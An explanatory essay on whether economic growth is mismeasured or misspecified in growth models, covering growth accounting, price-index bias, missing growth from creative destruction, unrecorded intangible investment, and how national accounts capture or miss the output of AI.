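# Whether economic growth has been underestimated and misspecified, and how AI could change the dynamics of growth models

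## What growth models measure and assume

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Economists study it with growth models, small sets of equations that connect output to workers, machines and knowledge. In most of these models, output per person in the richest economies rises by a steady percentage every year, about 2 percent in the United States. This picture could be wrong because statisticians have underestimated growth, because economists have fitted the wrong curve to it, or because they have misunderstood its cause.

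Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. If official figures miss half a percentage point of growth every year, true growth is 2.5 percent instead of 2, but the curve is still one of constant percentage growth, and we learn nothing about what drives it. *The Productivity J-Curve*, a working paper on how new technologies spread, makes this kind of claim about measurement. It argues that firms adopting a major technology first spend heavily on intangible investments, such as new business processes, which official output figures largely omit. Measured output is therefore too low in the early years, and measured productivity is too high later, when the investments raise output. A claim about the curve could be true even if the data were perfectly measured. Two rival mechanisms can also produce the same curve for a century. Growth of 2 percent a year might need only a constant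 number of researchers, or it might need a number that keeps rising, and the difference would show only when the number stopped rising.

### Output, productivity and growth accounting

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a given period. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. For the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026), defines it as covering what labour and property located in the country produce. Dividing real GDP by population gives output per person, and dividing output by hours worked gives labour productivity.

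Removing price changes takes judgment. If spending on software rises 10 percent and prices stay the same, real software output rises 10 percent. If the price of software of a given quality also falls 10 percent, real output rises 22 percent (1.10 / 0.90 = 1.22). Such corrections can change estimates of total growth. *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) put real growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, and the bureau raised the figure to 4.3 percent four weeks later. Software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, and *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (IANS, 2026) attributes the software revision mainly to revised data on producer prices.

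To explain output, economists relate it to inputs through a production function. The standard one is the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is real output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and α is a number between zero and one. Output doubles if both inputs double, but rises by only 26 percent if capital alone doubles and α is one third. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the measured quantities of capital and labour do not explain.

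Nobody observes A directly. Economists back it out by growth accounting, which turns the production function into a sum of growth rates:

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

If markets pay each input what it adds to output, α equals capital's share of national income, which statisticians can measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in 2025 output in American private business outside farming grew 2.6 percent, capital 2.7 percent and labour 1.1 percent. The labour figure includes a gain from a more skilled workforce. Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015) puts capital's share at 38.7 percent for 2012. If we round that to 0.4, capital contributes 0.4 × 2.7, or about 1.1 points of growth, and labour contributes 0.6 × 1.1, or about 0.7. That leaves roughly 0.8 or 0.9 points for TFP. The bureau, using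 more exact weights, reports 0.8.

TFP is a residual, so although it is often read as technology, it includes whatever the measured inputs miss. Its sources, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, include efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources. For example, as barriers to occupations fell, white men's share of American doctors and lawyers dropped from 94 percent in 1960 to 62 percent in 2008. Jones cites an estimate that this reallocation of talent, across all occupations, accounts for 15 to 20 percent of the growth in output per worker over that period. Such growth need not involve any invention, and it cannot be repeated once the barriers are gone. TFP also includes errors in measured output, so a productivity slowdown in the statistics may be real or may result from undercounting output.

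### Why capital runs out

Most later work builds on the model in Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). Earlier models by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar fixed the amount of capital needed per unit of output, which implied that a country with spare labour could double its growth rate by doubling the share of income it saved. Solow found this implausible and let the ratio of capital to output vary.

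In a numerical example with A and L fixed at 1 and α at one third, output is the cube root of capital. People save and invest 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year.

- With capital of 1, output is 1. Investment is 0.20 and wear is 0.05, so capital grows 15 percent in the year.
- With capital of 4, output is only 1.59. Investment is 0.32 and wear is 0.20, so capital grows about 3 percent.
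- With capital of 8, output is 2. Investment is 0.40 and wear is 0.40. Growth has stopped.

Each new machine adds less output than the one before because the same workers must spread themselves over more machines, but wear still takes 5 percent of every machine. Eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. A higher saving rate lets capital grow larger before this happens but doesn't prevent it. If the saving rate doubles to 40 percent, capital settles at 22.6 and output at 2.83, which is 41 percent higher than before, and growth stops again.

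In this model, growth in the number of workers raises total output, but only a rise in A can make the average worker permanently richer. When A rises, every machine yields more, so investment exceeds wear and the capital stock starts growing again. If A keeps rising at a steady rate, the economy settles on a balanced growth path, where output, capital and consumption all grow at constant rates. Output per worker then grows at the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α). With α at one third, TFP growth of 1.33 percent a year raises output per worker by 2 percent a year.

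The division by (1 − α) reflects a second round of effects, in which better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new capital, and that capital raises output again. Ordinary growth accounting credits this second round to capital, but Jones rearranges the sum to credit it to technology. American business output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013. In Jones's form, TFP contributed 2.0 points of that growth, education and other changes in the workforce contributed 0.3, and the ratio of capital to output contributed 0.1. The slowdown after 1973 came from TFP, whose contribution fell from 3.2 points a year in 1948–1973 to 0.8 in 1973–1990.

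Solow had reached a similar result for an earlier period using the ordinary method. Output per hour doubled between 1909 and 1949, and Solow (1987) recalled in *Growth Theory and After* that seven eighths of the increase came from "technical change in the broadest sense" and one eighth from capital. Solow warned against relying on the exact numbers. The method assumes that market prices roughly match what each input adds to output, and that adding up very different machines and workers does not distort the result too badly. It also treats capital and technology as separate, although much new technology reaches production only inside new equipment. Solow called this embodiment and expected it to give investment a bigger role in the medium run. Edward Denison, the leading growth accountant of the time, looked for the effect in American data and found that it explained nothing extra. A later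 comparison of seven countries over the century to 1979 found faster technical progress where investment was faster, though the causation could run either way.

The larger gap in the model is that nothing in it explains why A rises. Later models fill this gap with an idea production function, an equation for how research effort turns into new knowledge.

### The Kaldor facts and the American record

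Growth theorists chose their models to fit six regularities that the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor set out in 1961. As Jones and Romer (2010) summarise them, output per worker and capital per worker both grow at sustained rates. The return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of national income going to capital and labour are all stable. The sixth regularity is that growth rates differ among fast-growing countries.

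A balanced growth path with a Cobb-Douglas production function reproduces the first five. Capital and output grow at the same rate, so their ratio is constant. Capital's share of income is always α, and its return, α times the ratio of output to capital, is therefore also constant. Economists chose this production function partly because it keeps the shares constant, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. The evidence for constant shares has also weakened. Labour's share of American business income averaged 65.8 percent between 1948 and 2000 but had fallen to 61.3 percent by 2012, and Jones was unsure whether the fall was temporary.

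The steady growth rate has held up better. American GDP per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars, an average increase of about 2 percent a year. The rate varied somewhat, averaging 1.76 percent from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. Within the later period, it was 2.50 percent from 1950 to 1973 and 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995. Recent growth is in the same range. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026), put output per person in the third quarter of 2026 at 1.8 percent above a year earlier, before the upward revision to that quarter.

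Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived during those 150 years. Jones, quoted by the blog Conversable Economist in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), observes that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. The blog suggests that it may have taken all of these inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent. If so, steady growth is not guaranteed, and it would have slowed had the inventions stopped. The record doesn't rule out faster growth either. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. The period of steady growth is also short by historical standards, since income per person in Western Europe and the United States took from the year 1 to 1820 to double.

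### Inputs that replace each other and inputs that need each other

Solow's argument that accumulating capital cannot sustain growth by itself depends on how poorly machines substitute for workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Gas and oil have a high σ in a power station that can burn either, because the operator switches to oil when gas becomes slightly more expensive. Trucks and drivers have a σ close to zero because a second truck delivers nothing without a second driver, but self-driving trucks would raise it.

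Small differences in σ can have large effects on output when one input becomes abundant. Suppose one unit each of two equally important inputs produces one unit of output, and the first input then grows to 100 units while the second stays fixed. Output rises to 50.5 if the inputs are perfect substitutes, to 10 if σ is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), and to 1.98 if σ is 0.5. In the last case, output can never exceed 2, however much the first input grows. When σ is below 1, each input is essential in the sense that a fixed supply of it limits how far output can rise. As the other input grows, the scarce input's share of income rises if σ is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1.

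*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews evidence that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is no higher than one in today's economy. Lasting growth therefore has to come from technology that makes labour more productive, as in Solow's model. Trammell and Korinek's argument that growth models have the wrong mechanism depends on σ. If AI made capital a good enough substitute for labour, machines could build more machines without running short of workers. Diminishing returns would then no longer halt accumulation, and the growth rate and labour share would no longer be steady. Trammell and Korinek do not assign a probability to this outcome. A century and a half of steady growth is weak evidence against it, because σ was low throughout.

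### Three curves

In exponential growth, output rises by a constant percentage each year. Two alternatives have serious support. In additive growth, output rises by a constant amount each year, so the percentage rate falls. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises so fast that the equation gives infinite output at a finite date, called a singularity. The simplest case is a growth rate proportional to the level of output. All three curves below start from 100 and grow 2 percent in the first year.

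| Years elapsed | Additive: 100 + 2t | Exponential: 100 × 1.02^t | Hyperbolic: 100 × 51/(51 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 10 | 120 | 122 | 124 |
| 25 | 150 | 164 | 196 |
| 40 | 180 | 221 | 464 |
| 50 | 200 | 269 | 5,100 |
| 51 | 202 | 275 | infinite |

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop holding before the date of the singularity. Long before then, the curves are hard to tell apart. After ten years, the highest and lowest differ by about 3 percent, much less than the nearly 20 percent fall in American output per person over four years of the Great Depression. Separating additive from exponential growth takes many decades of data and a formal statistical test.

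Measurement error can also make exponential growth look additive. On the additive curve, the growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent over fifty years. The official figures would show much the same path for an economy that grew 2 percent every year if statisticians missed a little more growth each year, up to one percentage point by the end. A constant error would lower the measured growth rate but would not make it decline over time.

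### Level effects

A similar confusion arises over how a new technology affects growth. A level effect is a one-time rise in output that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. In Solow's model, the higher saving rate raised output by 41 percent, and then output stopped rising. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as the standard example in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. Productivity grew faster while households and firms were installing electric light, and the boost ended once nearly everyone had it. Baily and colleagues expect longer-lived effects from general-purpose technologies, which spread widely and prompt many further inventions, and from inventions that improve research itself. Even these effects need not be permanent. On Jones's reading of the American record, electricity and computers did not change the long-run growth rate.

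While a level effect is under way, it can look more impressive than a growth effect. Suppose an economy grows 2 percent a year, and a new technology raises its output by a total of 10 percent, spread over ten years. Growth runs at about 3 percent for the decade and then returns to 2 percent. If a different technology instead raised growth permanently to 2.5 percent, output would overtake the first scenario after about twenty years. After a century, the economy would be 63 percent richer than it would have been without the technology, compared with 10 percent in the first scenario.

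## Whether official statistics understate past growth

To remove price changes from GDP, statisticians divide spending by a price index, which tracks changes in the price of the same purchases. If the index overstates inflation, official figures understate growth. For example, if spending rises 5 percent and the index rises 3 percent, but prices really rose by only 2 percent, official figures show growth of about 2 percent when output grew by about 3 percent.

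The best-known American price index is the Consumer Price Index (CPI), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from the prices households pay. Its errors only partly affect growth figures. Eldridge (1999), an economist at the bureau, calculated that components of the CPI are used to deflate about 57 percent of the business output in its productivity statistics. If every other price index were accurate, overstating CPI inflation by one percentage point would lower measured productivity growth by about 0.6 points. The other indexes are probably inaccurate too, since those for producer, import and export prices use similar methods and can share the same faults, as Moulton (2018) notes in *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity*.

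An ideal price index would compare the least a household must spend at two dates to be equally well off. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in their *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, illustrate the difficulty by asking whether you would rather spend a thousand dollars from the 1893 Sears mail-order catalogue or the 1993 one. Official indexes imply that a household in 1993 needed more than ten times the income of 1893 to live equally well. Bresnahan and Gordon think most people would name a much lower multiple, such as three, five or seven. Compared with an official multiple of ten, those answers imply that the index overstated inflation by roughly 1.2, 0.7 or 0.4 points a year. The answers are guesses about preferences, and they depend on the goods being compared, since most people would rather buy steak at 1893 prices but video recorders from 1993.

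### The price of light

Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, replaced such guesses with measurements for a single product, lighting. He chose it because people have always wanted illumination, while the equipment that provides it has changed completely. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kilograms of wood, then lit a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil, and measured the brightness of each with a light meter.

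A 100-watt filament bulb gives about 1,000 lumen-hours of light in 40 minutes. According to Nordhaus's figures, as reported by HumanProgress, buying that much light took 5.4 hours of labour in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours in 1992. A conventional price index misses most of this fall. It can track the prices of candles, kerosene and electricity, but it records no price drop when households switch from one to the next and get far more light for their money. Nordhaus found that conventional indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century, or between 3.5 and 4 percentage points a year.

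A rough calculation shows that light cannot be typical of the whole economy. We know today's incomes in today's dollars, so correcting an overstated price index lowers the estimate of past incomes. Official figures put American output per person in 1870 at around $3,000 in 2009 dollars. If every price index had overstated inflation by 3.6 points a year since then, the true figure for 1870 would be about $18 a year, and nobody could have lived on that. Many purchases, such as raw food, changed little over the period, and their prices really did rise many times over.

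### The Boskin Commission

In 1995 the Senate Finance Committee appointed five experts, led by the economist Michael Boskin, to estimate the total error in the CPI. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) concluded that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

| What the CPI missed | Example | Points a year |
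|---|---|---|
| Shoppers switching between categories | From apples to bananas | 0.15 |
| Shoppers switching within a category | From one variety of apple to another | 0.25 |
| Shoppers switching to cheaper stores | From local shops to discounters | 0.10 |
| Better quality and new products | Video recorders, mobile phones | 0.60 |

The errors from switching arose because the CPI priced a fixed basket. When beef became more expensive and households bought chicken instead, the basket still contained the old quantity of beef, so its cost rose faster than households' bills. Few critics disputed this part of the estimate. In 1999 the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a new averaging formula that largely removed the error from switching within categories.

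New products lower the cost of living first when they launch and then, usually, as better production cuts their prices. Economists count the launch as a price cut because they treat a product that does not yet exist as if its price were just high enough that nobody would buy it. The bureau added video recorders and mobile phones to the CPI a decade or more after they reached the market, when their prices had fallen by 80 percent or more. The commission's estimate included the price cuts missed because of late entry, but generally not the gain from the launch itself.

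Statisticians can use hedonic regression to adjust prices for improvements to existing products. They compare the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as a computer's memory, and then subtract the value of added features from the price increase. The commission divided the CPI into 27 categories but had too few such studies to cover them all, so it often borrowed an estimate from a similar category. It found no evidence of quality error in eight categories and estimated errors of up to 5.6 percent a year in the other 19, with the largest in appliances and electronics.

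Economists at the bureau called this guesswork and pointed out that they already made large quality adjustments. The commission's defenders replied that assuming zero error for an unstudied product is also a guess. Other critics thought the estimate too low because it left out most of the value of new products. But counting every popular novelty as progress would be a mistake. Bresnahan and Gordon give the example of hemlines, which fall and later rise again. If each change counted as a valuable new product, measured welfare would keep rising for as long as the fashion cycle continued.

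Robert Gordon, a member of the commission, revised its estimate in *The Boskin Commission Report: A Retrospective One Decade Later* (2006). He reported that the CPI had understated inflation in clothing and rents over much of the twentieth century, and so lowered the estimated error from quality and new products to 0.4 points. Data for 2000–2006 also showed that consumers' switching between categories mattered much more than the commission had thought, which raised that part of the estimate. His revised total for 1995–96 was 1.2 or 1.3 points.

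Moulton estimates that the overstatement had fallen to about 0.85 points by 2018. Money and Banking's *Inflation and Price Measurement* (2018) gives the same figure for the CPI and about 0.5 points for the price index of personal consumption expenditures, the consumer index in the GDP accounts. Health care may account for a good part of the remaining overstatement, because it makes up 17 percent of American GDP and its quality is hard to price. In the Spring 2026 issue of the International Productivity Monitor, Calvin Ackley and colleagues measure the sector's output by patients' health gains instead of the number of services, and find substantial productivity growth that is largely absent from official statistics.

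### Products that vanish

More than 3 percent of the items in the CPI leave the market each month. If the same producer replaces an item, statisticians can compare the old and new versions. If a rival's product replaces it, they usually impute the missing price change from the average among surviving products. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, argue that this imputation misses growth because the rival's product is often better.

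Suppose that 80 percent of products do not improve and their prices rise 4 percent. Existing producers improve another 10 percent of products, and the quality-adjusted prices of these fall 6 percent. Rivals replace the last 10 percent with better products, and quality-adjusted prices there also fall 6 percent. True inflation is 2 percent. Statisticians who ignore the last group and average the rest get 2.9 percent. If spending grows 4 percent, they report real growth of 1.1 percent when the true figure is 2 percent.

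Nobody observes the quality of every replacement, so Aghion and colleagues infer it from market shares. If new products are better value than the survivors, customers move to them and the survivors' share shrinks:

missing growth = log(S₀ / S₁) / (σ − 1)

S₀ and S₁ are the continuing producers' market shares in the first and second years, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between competing products. Suppose the continuing producers' share fell from 97 percent to 95.5 percent because entrants gained more business than closing producers gave up. Missing growth is then about 0.5 percent if σ is 4, but half that if σ is 7, because customers who switch easily will do so for a smaller improvement.

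No dataset follows every product in the economy, so the researchers used census records of workplaces instead. These records give the number of employees at every private nonfarm workplace that has any. The researchers treated a workplace's share of employment as its market share and assumed that new products come from new workplaces. They waited five years before counting a new workplace, to give it time to grow.

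The 2018 version of the paper puts missing growth at 0.54 percentage points a year from 1983 to 2013. Measured productivity growth, expressed as its full long-run effect on output per worker, was 1.87 percent a year. Adding the two gives true growth of 2.41 percent, so official figures missed more than a fifth of it. Hotels and restaurants account for 0.18 points of the missing growth and retail for 0.15, perhaps because national chains opened branches across the country. Manufacturing accounts for only 0.01.

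The half point depends heavily on the assumptions. Raising σ − 1 by a quarter lowers the estimate to 0.43 points, and reducing it by a quarter raises the estimate to 0.72. Counting new workplaces immediately instead of after five years gives 0.23. A second method, which infers rates of innovation from how firms grow, enter and close, gives 0.99. Health care, construction and education contribute nothing, but only because the researchers had no usable estimates of σ for those sectors and treated their products as perfect substitutes. Aghion and colleagues regard their figure as additional to the commission's quality error, but adding it to the commission's total would count some growth twice, since a new discount store can raise both estimates.

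### Free goods

Web searches, Wikipedia and social networks are free to use, so they add nothing directly to consumer spending in GDP. Moulton describes two attempts to value them. Erik Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh based their estimate on the time people spend online and valued the services at more than $100 billion. Leonard Nakamura and colleagues based theirs on the cost of producing services funded by advertising, and their estimate was lower. Online advertising had largely displaced print advertising, which had also subsidised content for readers.

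Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, argue that most of the value people get from free services does not belong in GDP. Users mainly give up their own time for these services, as they do when they watch television or play soccer with their children. GDP measures market production and has never included such benefits. On this view, free services benefit people more than GDP shows, but firms are not producing more than the statistics record.

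### Investment that the accounts leave out

Official figures also miss most of the intangible investment that *The Productivity J-Curve* describes. Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit a year, and for one year five of them stop to redesign the business. Output for sale falls to 95 while hours stay the same, so measured TFP falls 5 percent, even though the five were creating something of lasting value. The next year the five return to their usual work and the new design raises total output to 103, so measured TFP is 3 percent above where it started. Statisticians attribute that gain to technology, but it is the return on an investment they never recorded. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J, which gives the paper its name.

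In equation form, the error in TFP growth is:

measured − true = θ × [g_A − (g_I − g_K)]

θ is unrecorded investment as a share of output, g_A is measured TFP growth, g_I is the growth of unrecorded investment, and g_K is the growth of ordinary capital. Suppose θ is 0.1, measured TFP grows 1 percent and ordinary capital grows 2 percent. If unrecorded investment grows 12 percent a year, official figures understate TFP growth by 0.9 points. If its growth slows to 2 percent, they overstate TFP growth by 0.1. Even a large amount of unrecorded investment causes little error unless it is growing at a different rate from other capital.

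Ahmed Bounfour and colleagues, also in the Spring 2026 issue of the International Productivity Monitor, estimated the error for five countries. Using data on listed firms from 2006 to 2020, they related each firm's market value to its buildings, machinery, research, software and organisational capital. If a dollar of software is associated with more than a dollar of market value, they attribute the excess to unrecorded investments made alongside it and revise TFP growth accordingly.

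For the United States, they find that official figures understated TFP growth in almost every year, by as much as 1.6 percentage points in 2019. Software accounted for up to 1.4 points of the understatement, and research for no more than 0.4. Errors in France, Germany and the United Kingdom were much smaller, and Japan's were close to zero apart from a small understatement in the early 2010s. The researchers suggest that American firms bore the cost of developing new software, which European and Japanese firms then used. They also think that firms in Japan and continental Europe were more reluctant to reorganise.

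The 1.6-point figure is a peak, so it should not be added to growth in every year. It also depends on investors valuing unrecorded capital correctly, but share prices reflect market power and optimism too. The researchers estimated each firm's software partly from industry averages rather than observing it directly. *The Productivity J-Curve* used a different method and put the largest error from software after 2006 at 0.7 points.

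### Whether the errors explain the slowdown

A constant error lowers measured growth equally in every year, so only a growing error could make steady growth look like a slowdown. The estimates of growth missed through vanished products show little sign of one:

| Period | Measured growth (%) | Missing growth (points) | Corrected growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1995 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 2.32 |
| 1996–2005 | 2.68 | 0.48 | 3.16 |
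| 2006–2013 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.63 |

Measured growth fell by 1.70 percentage points between the last two periods, and missing growth rose by 0.17 points, so missing growth accounts for about a tenth of the slowdown. According to the second method, which is based on how firms grow, missing growth fell over time. The CPI's overstatement of inflation also shrank after 1996. When such an error shrinks, true growth slows by more than measured growth does.

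Byrne and colleagues tested whether measurement errors could explain the slowdown in American productivity. Labour productivity in business grew about 3.25 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, and its growth then fell by more than 1.75 percentage points. Had the earlier pace continued, business output in 2015 would have been $3 trillion higher, a gap much bigger than even the larger estimate for free online services. Official price data missed improvements in computers and communications equipment, but this mattered more before 2004, when the United States made more of the equipment itself, so correcting for it makes the slowdown slightly larger. Productivity growth also slowed in manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade, where measurement is relatively good.

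The J-curve estimates are the main evidence to the contrary, since they show a large error in American figures for the late 2010s, after Byrne and colleagues' data end. Bounfour and colleagues conclude that official figures may have exaggerated that decade's slowdown. But productivity growth also slowed in Europe and Japan, where they find little error, so unrecorded investment cannot explain the slowdown in general.

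Growth models therefore still have to account for the slowdown, but a constant measurement error would change some of their parameters. Aghion and colleagues point out that if the same research effort produced more growth than official figures show, ideas may not be getting harder to find as quickly as those figures suggest.

A constant error in measured growth also has a large effect on income levels. Over fifty years, income multiplies by 2.69 at 2 percent annual growth and by 3.44 at 2.5 percent, or 28 percent more. Suppose a household has $100,000 today. If growth was 2 percent, as in the official figures, an equivalent household fifty years ago had about $37,000 in today's money, but if growth was really 2.5 percent, it had only about $29,000. Many people who appear only to have matched their parents' standard of living would then have exceeded it.

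## Whether GDP misses what AI produces

Price indexes are poorly suited to products that improve quickly, and few products have improved as fast as AI. By some estimates, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by more than 90 percent a year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also notes in *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* that the US national accounts have no separate line for AI. AI's output could therefore be growing much faster than official figures indicate.

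### An AI sector as an island

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates the size of American AI production by treating all the country's data centres and AI laboratories as a single island economy. The island imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services, and invests in training new models. Its GDP is the value of its services and training minus the cost of its imports. In the actual national accounts, this activity is spread across cloud computing, software publishing, professional services and other industries.

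Korinek and McKelvey use the power needs of each type of chip and projections of data centres' power use to estimate how many hours the chips ran. They multiply those hours by the price of renting a chip, which gives $90 billion of computing in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The physical amount of computing rose from the equivalent of 3.4 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to 10.7 million. It grew faster than spending because newer chips do more calculations per dollar.

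Better algorithms also get more out of each calculation. AI companies use computing for inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and for training and research. The split is largely unobserved, so Korinek and McKelvey assume half for each. To measure progress in inference, they track the cheapest model at each level of performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token, roughly a fragment of a word, fell 35-fold a year. But answers to test questions became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the cost of a comparable answer fell 16-fold a year. For training, they use an earlier estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds a year. With both adjustments, AI production grew more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025.

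In 2025 the island produced $164 billion of AI services and $110 billion of training, and imported $12 billion of electricity and $11 billion of labour. Its GDP was therefore about $250 billion, or 0.8 percent of American GDP. That is 2.4 times the 2024 figure in dollars, but about 27 times after adjusting for quality.

Revenue equals price times quantity, so if output rises 27-fold and revenue only 2.4-fold, the average price must have fallen about 11-fold. Computer chips followed a milder version of this pattern for decades. Their performance improved enormously, but the price per unit of performance fell so much with each generation that the industry's share of GDP stayed modest.

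### How fast the price is falling

The research group Epoch AI estimated the price fall from different data. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI performance, has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The decline was slowest for game puzzles, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and fastest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. When a score was first reached, its price fell at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold.

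This is close to Korinek and McKelvey's 16-fold fall, but both estimates follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score, and many buyers pay for other models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) estimates how price varies with capability across all models on sale. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell only about 40 percent a year, and it did not fall in the last six months. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, though the data on tokens per task were limited.

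When Zhu instead followed the price of each existing model, the method the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for software in the CPI, prices fell only 7 percent a year. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. They introduce a better one at a similar price, and an index that follows individual models misses the improvement.

Benchmarks are also an unreliable basis for a price index. Zhu flagged six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models but greatly reduced the estimated price fall in two of three statistical treatments. Benchmark scores may therefore rank models correctly without measuring how much better one is than another, which a price index requires.

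### What this could add to growth

A sector's contribution to real GDP growth is approximately:

contribution = share of GDP × log(real output this year / real output last year)

For a sector that makes up 0.8 percent of GDP and whose output rises 27-fold, this is 0.8 × 3.3, or 2.6 percentage points, where 3.3 is the natural logarithm of 27. The logarithm allows for the price falling as output rises. Multiplying the share by the raw growth of 2,600 percent would give 21 points, as if the last unit of computing were worth as much as the first.

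About 0.7 of the 2.6 points comes from higher spending, which needs no quality adjustment. The other 1.9 points come from the fall in price, and that figure depends on whose price estimate we use. The table applies each estimate to the whole sector for illustration.

| Price estimate | Fall in a year | Contribution to growth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 2.1 |
| Korinek and McKelvey, whole sector | 11-fold | 1.9 |
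| Zhu, constant capability | 40 percent | 0.4 |
| Zhu, individual models | 7 percent | under 0.1 |

When output changes this much, the result also depends on the formula. AI's share of GDP was only about 0.35 percent in 2024, so using the average of the 2024 and 2025 shares lowers the total from 2.6 points to 1.9. The official formula averages growth at 2024 prices with growth at 2025 prices. The extra AI output would add about 9 points to growth at 2024 prices and about 0.8 at 2025 prices, for an average of roughly 5. Korinek and McKelvey put the possible boost at 2 points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They call these upper bounds because they assume that every improvement in AI passes straight into the goods and services that final buyers receive.

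### Why we cannot add it to GDP

Most AI services are inputs that other firms use up in production. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software company that pays $25 to use an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which the AI provider contributes $25 and the software company $75.

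Now suppose the code generator becomes twice as good at the same price. If statisticians adjusted for this, they would raise both the provider's real output and the software company's real inputs from $25 to $50, which would cut the software company's contribution from $75 to $50. The total would still be $100, so a poor price index for AI inputs would assign growth to the wrong industry but leave total GDP unchanged. Real GDP rises only if the software company produces more or better programs, and whether official figures capture that depends on the price index for custom software.

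The AI price index affects total GDP directly when AI is a final product, such as a household's chatbot subscription, an export or an investment. The largest candidate is training, which could count as investment because the national accounts already treat research and development that way. Free chatbots raise the same question as other free online services, which is whether GDP misses the value they provide to users.

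Chips need separate treatment because the United States imports most of them. American investment in computing equipment has reached about $400 billion a year, but net imports of that equipment have grown almost as much, and GDP subtracts imports. Better quality adjustment would raise both figures, so the effects on GDP would largely cancel out.

GDP does, however, miss some of the American value in these imports. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives the example of a chip that Nvidia designs in the United States. Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make the chip and sells it abroad for $40,000. An American data centre then buys it inside a server for $50,000. The accounts add $50,000 of investment and subtract $50,000 of imports, so GDP doesn't change. They should also add $30,000 of exports for Nvidia's contribution, but they miss it because the chip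 never leaves an American port and nobody pays separately for the design.

Using Nvidia's American profits as a proxy, Epoch AI estimates that this gap lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. This estimate is more reliable than the quality adjustments because it doesn't require judging how good a model is. If Nvidia's profits kept growing exponentially, the error in measured growth could approach 2 percentage points a year by the end of 2028. If they grew only as fast as the economy, measured GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be about right.

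### When AI replaces a purchased service

AI could even cause measured GDP to fall. In *AI Dark Output*, the research company SemiAnalysis describes a firm that used to buy a human-resources service for $10,000 and now does the same work itself with $10 of computing. SemiAnalysis says this reduces GDP by $9,990.

For a firm that buys the service as an input, this is wrong. Suppose the firm makes furniture, which it sells to households for $100,000, and ignore all other inputs:

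| Contribution to GDP | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human-resources company | $10,000 | $0 |
| Computing provider | $0 | $10 |
| Furniture maker | $90,000 | $99,990 |
| Total | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The furniture maker's profit rises by as much as the two suppliers' combined income falls. If competition then forces it to cut its prices by $9,990, GDP in dollars drops to $90,010. But the price index for furniture drops by 10 percent, so real GDP stays the same. Real GDP rises if the human-resources staff go on to produce something else.

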